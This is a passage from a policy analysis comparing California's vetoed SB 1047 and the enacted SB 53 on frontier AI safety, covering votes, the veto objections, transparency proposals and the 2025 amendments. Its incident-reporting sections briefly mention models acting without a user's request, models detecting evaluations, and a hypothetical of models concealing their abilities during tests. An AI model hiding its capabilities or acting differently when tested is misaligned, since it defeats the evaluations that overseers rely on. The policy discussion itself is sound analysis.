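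SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Even if nobody was hurt, an incident would have qualified if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted without a user's request or because someone stole its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Hugging Face attack of 2026 would probably have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed how much it raised that risk.

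Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner without retaliation, even if the company had broken no law. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

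SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members, including experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The board would have approved the state's regulations on computing thresholds and audits, as well as its guidance on preventing harm, but it would have had no power to approve or stop a particular model.

The attorney general would have enforced SB 1047. If a violation caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a developer could have faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages, and the bill did not require prior harm for an injunction.

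### What the August amendments changed

Wiener had conceded a lot before the bill reached Newsom. The committee's June analysis and the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show the main changes.

| Subject | Before the August amendments | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
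| Supervision | A Frontier Model Division that reviews certifications, accredits auditors and charges fees | No division; developers report to the attorney general |
| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without the perjury clause |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |
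| Board | Five members | Nine members |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Protocol | Copy to the Frontier Model Division | Redacted copy to the public and the attorney general |

The change from assurance to care mattered because a developer can act carefully and still be unable to guarantee a result. Courts also know the standard of reasonable care from ordinary negligence cases. After the veto, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said developers were now more aware that they already had to meet that standard.

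Losing the Frontier Model Division was probably the larger concession. The attorney general's office could have sued, but the bill gave it no staff of AI specialists who might later help write a stricter law. The bill became stricter in other respects, as the last two rows of the table show. The amendments replaced agency supervision with publication and private audits. This moved SB 1047 toward the policy core, but the bill kept the release bar that sets it apart.

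### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). It then cleared the Assembly's privacy committee 8 to 0 and its judiciary committee 9 to 1. On August 28 the full Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the same final totals. Some news reports gave lower totals, perhaps because Assembly members can add votes after the roll call.

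Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, even though the bill had become milder in most respects. Senators had paid little attention to it in May, but by August they had heard from much of the technology industry and from members of Congress.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). They wanted somewhat different things. The Center for AI Safety pointed to researchers' warnings that the next generation of models might have new dangerous capabilities. Economic Security California Action worried about Amazon, Google and Microsoft's control over computing power, and it valued a rule against price discrimination that is not in the final text. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owned an AI developer.

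The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed SB 1047. A coalition of them argued that the federal government was already working on testing guidelines and that a separate Californian standard would cause confusion without improving safety much. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, expected the bill to favor the largest existing models over new ones. Wiener replied that the bill would impose new duties on only a handful of companies, those spending more than $100 million to train a model. The Assembly committee agreed with him and called the requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry.

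OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, arguing that frontier AI needed federal rules and that the bill might slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom that month to veto it. They thought the bill gave too much weight to hypothetical catastrophes, required tests for which no agreed standards existed yet, and could discourage the release of open models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it separately. Some of these objections concerned the bill's strength, but the objection to state action would apply equally to a mild state law, so weakening the bill further could not have satisfied opponents who sincerely held that objection.

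In July, Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill only with amendments, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and much narrower enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the August amendments made some of the changes it had requested, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. The bill had to be weakened considerably to win even this cautious approval, which fell short of an endorsement, from the developer most sympathetic to it.

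### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI, and he wrote that it must adopt safety protocols and enforceable penalties. He objected that SB 1047 chose the wrong targets on too little evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had followed the bill closely, answered the message line by line in his newsletter, thezvi.

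Newsom asked whether rules should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks. SB 1047 used both. Whether developers had to test a model depended on its size, and whether they could release it depended on its risk. Since a model's risk is unknown before testing, it is hard to avoid using some easily measured criterion to choose which models to test. An earlier version of the bill had exempted large models whose developers could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, which came closer to what Newsom wanted. The June amendments removed that exemption, which Mowshowitz blamed on the bill's opponents.

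Newsom's best factual point was his warning that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so. Developers can give a small model much of a large one's ability by training it on the large one's outputs, and a model built for biology may need far less computing power than a general chatbot. The agency that set the thresholds could not have extended the law to such models, because the statute fixed the $100 million minimum. But such a gap is normally a reason to extend a law, and it justifies a veto only if the law also does harm where it applies or makes the gap harder to close later.

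Few commentators believed a broader bill would have fared better. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto one, and noted that less than two weeks earlier the governor had said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect". The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for startups. The two worries conflict because covering smaller models would put duties on smaller companies.

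Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where people use an AI system, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He was partly right, since a developer whose covered model only answered customers' questions would still have needed a protocol and an audit. But those duties would have applied once to the model, not to each use of it, and businesses that used the model would have had no duties unless they fine-tuned it on a very large scale.

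How much the setting matters depends on the harm. A system that decides on loans needs different rules from one that recommends films, even if both run on the same model. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask any general model that has the knowledge, whatever its developer intended. Mowshowitz argued on these grounds that restricting uses would fail against catastrophic risk and would put heavier burdens on ordinary businesses. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared the worry about burdens on businesses. The journalist Timothy Lee defended rules on uses, arguing that safety is not a property of the model alone. His argument is more convincing for models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can monitor users and cut them off, than for models that anyone can download and alter.

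Newsom's claim that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" is an argument about political crowding out, and the nudge experiments give it some support. But the risk grows as a law gets weaker. A law with outside audits and a bar on dangerous releases gives the public better reason to feel safe than one that only requires companies to publish and follow their own plans. His objection therefore applies more strongly to the kind of law he signed a year later.

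Finally, Newsom wanted policy to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he cited risk analyses by state agencies and forthcoming guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. In 2024 the evidence was thin. According to the Assembly committee, the bill concerned models so advanced they were "not yet known to exist", and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. That was a fair reason to hesitate over a legal bar on release, but a poor one for rejecting testing, record-keeping and incident reports, which would have produced some of the missing evidence. The bill also required the state's guidance to be consistent with the AI Safety Institute's.

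Wiener's statement on the veto, which Mowshowitz reprinted, compared the bill with having no law and did not answer these points one by one. Wiener said that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public, and that Congress was paralyzed, so the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. This comparison greatly weakens the objection about gaps in coverage, because the gaps were larger without the bill. It weakens the objection about evidence less, because a law based on a mistaken picture of the risk can be worse than no law.

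### A weaker law or a different one

Read literally, Newsom's veto message called for a different law, one that would cover small models as well as large ones, take into account how people use them, and change as new evidence emerged. He did not object specifically to audits, the shutdown capability, whistleblower protection or the attorney general's powers, and he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only to describe it. Apart from general remarks about stringent standards and lost innovation, nothing in the message suggests that he would have signed the same bill without its audits.

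Most of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 would also apply to any law with the same threshold. A disclosure law that starts at 10^26 operations still selects models by size, misses small dangerous ones and ignores the setting in which a model is used. Only the objection about evidence becomes much weaker, because disclosure supplies evidence and restricts little. Newsom nonetheless signed SB 53, which has that threshold. He may have changed his mind, partly on the advice of the expert group he appointed after the veto. If he did not, his objections about scope did not decide the 2024 veto.

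Mowshowitz offered three other explanations for the veto: concern for the industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. It is unclear from the public record which mattered most, but all three are reasons to expect a lighter bill to do better, and one did. Mowshowitz's own forecast was less accurate. He expected California to turn toward burdensome rules on how AI is used, and he called SB 1047 probably the most "light touch" bill that anyone was going to get, but the next frontier AI bill to reach Newsom was lighter.

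Mowshowitz also tried to test whether the bill would have hurt the industry. On September 17, Newsom's remarks cut the odds that he would sign it from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, a betting site. Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in the share prices of large technology companies that day, or on the first trading day after the veto. This is evidence against the most dire warnings, since a law that crippled AI development should have affected Nvidia's share price. It doesn't rule out smaller costs, because a 26-point fall in the odds would move a share price by only about a quarter of the bill's full effect, and a few million dollars in audit fees would be too small to detect in the share price of a company worth trillions.

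### How close the bill came

SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law. Both houses had passed it with clear majorities, and it was popular. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, worked with Ball, an opponent of the bill, on neutral wording for a survey, which found 62% in favor and 25% against. Mowshowitz accepted the usual reply that most voters had not thought much about the matter, and a governor risks little by disappointing voters on an issue they rarely consider.

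The legislature could not easily have overridden the veto. An override needs two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill's 30 votes in the final Senate vote would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. California's legislature had also not overridden a veto for more than forty years, so it might not have tried even with a larger majority.

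The chance of a strong law in 2025 therefore depended mostly on whether the same governor would sign a similar bill. Judging by the betting odds, that chance was roughly between 20%, the figure after his remarks, and 46%, the figure before them. Ball thought even 20% was too high, because he found the veto obvious after the remarks. If the legislature had an 80% chance of passing such a bill again, the combined chance of a strong law was between 16% and 37%, and the veto itself is a reason to prefer the lower end.

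With the earlier values of 10 for the strong rule and 3 for the mild one, if the strong rule has a 16% chance of becoming law, the mild law is the better choice even if it rules out the strong one entirely. If the chance is 37%, the mild law is still better as long as it leaves more than a 10% chance of strengthening it later. Crowding out would have to be severe to make holding out for the strong rule the better choice, unless the mild law would still be available after another defeat.

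The range also covers only one year. Newsom's term was due to end in January 2027, and a new governor or a serious incident could raise the odds of a strong law well above 37%. Either could equally help someone who had accepted the mild law and wanted to strengthen it.

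## October 2024 to 2025: the case for starting with rules both sides accept

About two weeks after the veto, Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to become dangerous soon, published a joint proposal in TIME to start with rules that both sides of the dispute could accept. Over the next year, other researchers and Newsom's expert group argued along similar lines. Together they made four arguments that are easy to confuse. The rules would be useful whoever turned out to be right about AI (robustness), they could pass (feasibility), they would last because both sides had accepted them (legitimacy), and they would produce the evidence that stronger rules depend on (information).

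### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

Ball and Kokotajlo began their article, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, with the uncertainty about AI's future. They noted that some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected machines smarter than people. The leading companies knew most about where the technology was going, but they had largely stopped publishing their research. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that an uninformed public would either pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should. They also objected on democratic grounds that a company could build a system of world-changing power while only its staff and a few senior officials knew about it.

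They proposed four measures:

- When a developer first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, it would tell the public that the capability exists but not how it achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behavior from unintended behavior.
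- Developers would publish safety cases, which are their arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed. They would not need a regulator's approval.
- Employees would get whistleblower protection, starting from the text in the final version of SB 1047.

Each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment. The list contained no incident reporting, outside audits or liability. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while this proposal would have required it to explain in public why it thought the model was safe. The developer could release the model even if nobody found the explanation convincing. The duty to announce new capabilities also depended on the developer's own plan, so a developer that set high thresholds would have had little to announce.

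### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar list from a very different view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They also proposed "no regret" policies that would help even if they were wrong. These included transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical expertise in government, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.

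They excluded other policies from this group because the value of those policies depends on who is right. Encouraging the open release of models would help if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed licenses for building or distributing powerful models because they expected licensing to concentrate the market and make society depend on a few companies' defenses. They thought liability suited AI better than rules that require regulators to predict risks before deployment, but warned that courts would struggle to establish causation and that lawsuits could discourage development.

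Meanwhile, Kokotajlo was writing AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. It appeared in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find few. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) in the magazine Asterisk. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

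| Subject | What both camps accept | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI 2027 authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon |
| Benchmarks | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests | How much the scores reveal about AI's ability to do people's jobs |
| Alignment (making AI act as people intend) | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on very capable systems |
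| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would lead to an explosion in capability or run into limits outside the lab |
| Oversight of developers | Mandatory transparency, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and safe harbors for researchers | None stated |

They also agreed that current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that governments need more expertise, and that wider use of AI in the economy is generally good. They did not agree on what AI fundamentally is. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

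Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had already explained how such an agreement could work. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people adopt a rule without settling why it is right. The method suits urgent practical problems when the underlying disagreement will not end soon. One of their examples was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with conflicting philosophies supported.

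Stix and Maas wanted to unite people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with people worried about far more capable systems. They expected the two groups to have more influence on policymakers together, and warned that public quarrels could make both look like ordinary interest groups. They also thought agreements between the two groups could produce rules that don't assume further advances in AI but remain useful when those advances come. A rule that fits any architecture has much the same advantage.

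### The working group's report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished its work in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers would draw on developers' knowledge of their own systems but outsiders could check developers' claims.

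For the "trust" part, they wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, tests before release, and the effects of their models in use. They cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency, in which the average was 31% for disclosures about reducing risks and 15% for disclosures about the effects of models in use.

Bommasani and colleagues asked for more than disclosure. They considered third-party assessment essential because developers do not fully understand their own models and have a commercial interest in the results. Many companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, so the group supported a legal safe harbor for researchers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in March 2024. The group also suggested that whistleblower laws might cover contractors, as well as conduct that is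 dangerous but legal, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.

The group favored mandatory incident reports from developers alongside voluntary reports from users. It advised starting with a narrow list of reportable events, so that reports would not overwhelm officials, and giving agencies enough authority to widen the list later. The group also wanted officials to be able to replace the measures that determine which developers a law covers, because it thought training compute should serve at most as a first filter.

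Its recommendations were still much weaker than SB 1047. The group did not propose a power to block a model's release, and its most specific proposal for outside assessment was a safe harbor for researchers who choose to test a model. A safe harbor reduces the risk to those researchers but, unlike a yearly audit requirement, does not ensure that anyone examines the company.

The working group drew its main historical lessons from internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels. The internet's early designers built it for a small community of trusted users, and security flaws persisted long after millions of strangers had joined. In 1988, a student's experimental program spread out of control and disabled or slowed 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Companies and governments still pay for weaknesses that would have been cheaper to fix at the start. The group concluded that governments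 should act early, while they still can.

The tobacco case bears more directly on crowding out. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required each cigarette pack to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line over a stronger warning, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal regulation then preempted stronger action by the states. The group used the case to argue for more transparency and independent checks, but it is also an example of an industry accepting a mild disclosure rule that kept stronger ones out. Preemption was much of the reason stronger rules were blocked, and California cannot preempt other states' rules.

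The group also described successes, including pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outside testing. The group said it was not claiming AI companies had the same motives. Its argument does not depend on that claim, since a well-meaning company can also underestimate risks when its income depends on releasing a product.

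### Robustness: useful whoever is right

Disclosure rules are robust to uncertainty about how fast AI develops. If it develops slowly, published test results help businesses and governments choose systems and help researchers find ordinary faults. If it develops quickly, those results may be the public's only warning. Requiring a company to describe its safety work does little harm in either case, but a licensing system could restrict competition for years to prevent a danger that never arrives.

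But a rule that is useful in every case may still not be the best choice. Suppose disclosure is worth 1 whether AI develops slowly or quickly, while licensing is worth 6 if it develops quickly and −4 if it develops slowly. Licensing is then the better choice for anyone who thinks fast development is more than 50% likely. Someone who puts the chance at 70% values licensing at 3 on average, three times as much as disclosure, and so can sincerely support disclosure while considering it a poor substitute for licensing. Agreement between Kokotajlo and Narayanan is good evidence that disclosure is worth having, but not that it is enough.

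The most serious objection to the robustness argument is that disclosure alone does not make a model safer. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that transparency alone does not repair harm or prevent it from recurring. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives an example. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers' safety work, pointed out that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security it would need if its chief executive's forecast of AGI by 2026 came true. Outsiders can make such a criticism only if they know something about a company's plans, but making it does not secure the company's computers.

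Supporters reply that publicity changes how companies behave. The working group hoped that verified disclosure would produce a "race to the top", because careless companies would attract scrutiny. This is plausible where customers or courts can punish a careless company, but less convincing for catastrophic risk, because people can't avoid a pandemic by choosing a different chatbot. If capabilities advance very quickly, a company may also have too little time to respond to criticism. Disclosure is therefore robust in that it helps in every scenario, though it may help least in the one that most worries Kokotajlo.

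### Feasibility: a rule that can pass

Ball and Kokotajlo were right that transparency would win wide support. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, also called for more transparency, and California enacted a disclosure law within a year of their article.

The usual objection is that a rule everyone accepts may not constrain anyone. Stix and Maas warned that a badly written agreement could settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which each side interprets differently. They called this the worst of both worlds, because people would stop discussing their disagreement without getting a usable policy. They proposed agreeing on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

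By that standard, Ball and Kokotajlo did fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published documents describing how their models should behave, so requiring such documents would have changed little for them, although it would have affected other developers. Requiring developers to announce capabilities before release and publish a full safety case for each model would have changed more across the whole industry.

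Even a specific rule can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. Bommasani and colleagues cited an earlier New York law on AI hiring software, under which self-assessment led to widespread "null compliance". Outsiders saw little compliance but could not tell whether companies were breaking the law or had concluded that it did not cover them. It is easier to check whether a frontier AI law applies, because it covers few companies and revenue is easier to verify than how an employer uses hiring software.

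People who agree that developers should publish their plans can still disagree about which developers should have to. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted laws to cover large developers, whereas the working group cautioned against the usual measures of company size.

People who support "transparency" can also disagree about what it should involve. Kokotajlo later worked on another scenario, AI 2040, which he discussed with Lawfare. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* covers who should see companies' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centers. It is part of a proposed safety deal between the United States and China that would not require either country to trust the other. Many people who support publishing a safety framework would reject that plan.

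The joint statement poses a more direct problem for the feasibility argument because both camps supported independent audits during and after training, which California's new law did not require. Different beliefs about AI's future therefore cannot fully explain why the law stopped at disclosure. Companies and legislators also had to accept it, and they had other concerns, such as cost and whether states should regulate AI at all. The policy core that passed in 2025 reflected what the industry and the governor would accept, which was less than the two camps could agree on.

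### Legitimacy: shared rules last

The legitimacy argument is that a rule survives changes of government and public mood if people on both sides helped to shape it. Stix and Maas pointed to the scientists who campaigned against missile defenses during the Cold War. These scientists helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by agreeing on concrete goals and building links with Soviet colleagues. The treaty lasted thirty years, but it depended on continued support, and the United States withdrew in 2002 when its government no longer thought the treaty served American security.

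Stix and Maas expected this sort of weakness. People who agree on a rule for different reasons may not know which future events would divide them. For example, if companies reported no serious incidents in the first few years of a disclosure law, people who expected slow progress might call the law a success and oppose going further, while people who feared hidden dangers might take the lack of reports as proof that it had failed.

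They also described how an early compromise could prevent a better one. If two groups quickly settle on policy X, they may stop the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. The experts themselves would then crowd out the better policy, before voters or lobbyists had any effect. This did not happen to the people who wrote the joint statement, who endorsed audits after SB 53 had passed, but it may have happened to others who paid less attention once California had a law.

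A rule can also last without broad agreement at the start. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, despite earlier opposition from carmakers. In 1984, the year New York became the first state to require people to wear them, a Washington Post poll found that 65% of Americans opposed such laws. Most Americans now take these laws for granted. Seat belt rules did start small in one respect, since carmakers had to install belts before people had to wear them, but the second step took sixteen years and most people opposed it.

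### Information: evidence for stronger rules

The information argument matters most for the dispute about crowding out because it explains how a mild rule could lead to a stronger one. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that regulation should first help people find and study the risks of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. A mild rule can lead to a stronger one in this way only if companies report what they know, officials can interpret it, and lawmakers are willing to act on it.

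The obvious objection is that companies disclose only what suits them. By the late 1960s, research for the American Petroleum Institute had linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was dangerous and paid for research that made the dangers look doubtful.

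A company can also hide a risk by disclosing too much. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex information. Bommasani and colleagues noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so even an honest company may report misleading results.

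Selective reporting can make a reassuring safety report much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of new models have a dangerous capability. Developers publish reassuring reports for 90% of the safe models and, by leaving out awkward results, for 60% of the dangerous ones. A regulator who reads a reassuring report should then lower the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to about 14%. If outside testing cut the share of dangerous models with reassuring reports from 60% to 20%, the same report would lower the chance to about 5%. If safe and dangerous models were equally likely to get reassuring reports, the regulator would learn nothing from them about which models were dangerous.

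Disclosure is therefore less informative without verification. This is a problem for requiring disclosure first and audits later, because lawmakers might need audits to get the evidence that would justify requiring them. Whistleblowers and independent researchers can provide some verification in the meantime, which is a good reason for a first law to protect both. Reporting duties also need support. The working group noted low compliance with some mandatory reporting rules in medicine and suggested safe harbors or other incentives for those who report.

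The information argument can also become a reason for delay. Casper and colleagues warned that opponents of regulation had used demands for better evidence to protect the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. A legislature that has just passed a disclosure law can always say it should wait for another year of reports, and if those reports are thin, it may wait for better ones.

The information argument can be said to have worked only if a company reports, under a legal duty, something that officials and the public did not already know, and a legislature or agency then cites that report as a reason for changing a rule. Dropping a proposed rule because of such a report should also count, since Anthropic and others promised that transparency would help show whether more regulation was needed, and it might show that it was not.

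For example, incident reports might show that several developers had caught models concealing their abilities during tests, and California might respond by requiring outside testing. If states without a reporting law adopted the same requirement at the same time because of the same newspaper stories, the reports probably made little difference. The closest precedent in the working group's report is California's law on data breaches, which the legislature has amended several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared. Someone would still have to check whether that evidence came from the notices the law required.

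The strengthening that Newsom's advisers recommended in November 2026 does not pass this test, because it followed break-ins that had not come to light through SB 53. The result may change once the state publishes its first summary of incidents. If lawmakers still learn about dangerous incidents mainly from the press after several summaries, supporters should conclude that this part of their case has failed.

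They could make that judgment harder to avoid by saying in advance which findings would lead them to support a stronger rule. The working group recommended something similar to guard against "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. It wanted a concrete plan for analyzing company disclosures and using them in later decisions. Neither Ball and Kokotajlo in 2024 nor the joint statement named such findings, although the statement's authors were developing measures to show which of their forecasts was coming true. A legislature could tie stronger duties to such measures before anyone knows the results.

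## 2025: what SB 53 kept and what it dropped

In the summer of 2025, SB 53 contained two provisions that could have made it stronger without another vote in the legislature. One would have required independent audits from 2030, and the other would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature removed both before Newsom signed the bill on September 29. Strengthening SB 53 now requires a new bill and the governor's signature.

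### How the bill grew and shrank

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May 2025. In July, after Newsom's working group finished its report, Wiener added requirements to publish a safety protocol, release a transparency report with each new model, and report serious incidents. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the larger bill 10 to 0.

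The legislature then narrowed the bill. *SB 53* (2025), written by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a second hearing on September 11, listed 13 changes made between the July vote and the September 5 amendments. The committee attributed them to "opposition concerns" but did not say who had asked for each change.

Dropping the audits had no effect in the short run, because the first ones were more than four years away. But supporters now have to pass a new law to get audits that would otherwise have started unless opponents passed a law to stop them. This lowered p1 in the decision rule set out earlier, the chance that a stronger rule later replaces the mild one.

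The July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier, according to supporters' letters reprinted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). He would have had to ask the legislature for anything wider. The signed law gives him no such power, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature instead.

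Other amendments reduced what the state and the public would learn. They made some categories of incident reportable only if harm had already occurred. Under the signed law, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. It is unclear whether the July wording would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the amendment made the law less likely to cover incidents without casualties.

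Developers also no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally, and instead send the state confidential summaries. The legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, which left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without that protection. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.

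The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in safety plans and for asking for summaries in transparency reports. They still wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, objected to justifying redactions, and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Their position remained "oppose unless amended", and Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text.

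The cuts therefore did not win over the organized opposition, and the bill apparently did not need them to pass the legislature. The committee had approved the version with audits unanimously, and it approved the weaker one 12 to 1. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracking site. SB 1047 had received 48 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate, so the milder bill gained support in only one house. The legislature had already passed that much stronger bill, so the cuts probably did more to secure Newsom's signature than to gain votes.

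### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Duties before release | Test the model, take reasonable care, and withhold it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report; large developers must also follow their own safety framework |
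| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even without injury if the incident raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger; mostly after harm has occurred |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
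| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models approves rules and guidance; attorney general enforces | No new regulator; Office of Emergency Services receives reports, Department of Technology advises, attorney general enforces |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat; also damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

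SB 53 is stronger in some respects. It has no minimum training cost, so cheaper computing cannot exempt a model that crosses the operations threshold. Its fines also do not depend on harm, so the attorney general can seek a fine when a company fails to publish a required document.

But the fines are small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Under SB 1047, the cap for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for a model that cost $100 million or more to train. The total fine under SB 53 would depend heavily on how a court counted violations, since a company that ignored its safety framework for months might have committed one violation or many.

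Some published summaries still describe provisions that are not in the law. The United States Studies Centre gave the maximum fine as $10 million, and Government Technology reported that the law applied to companies that had invested more than $100 million in a model.

### What developers have to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe in a safety framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards those capabilities would trigger, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, even one that weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

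Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all of this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

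Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. This duty matters because a model can cause harm before release. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

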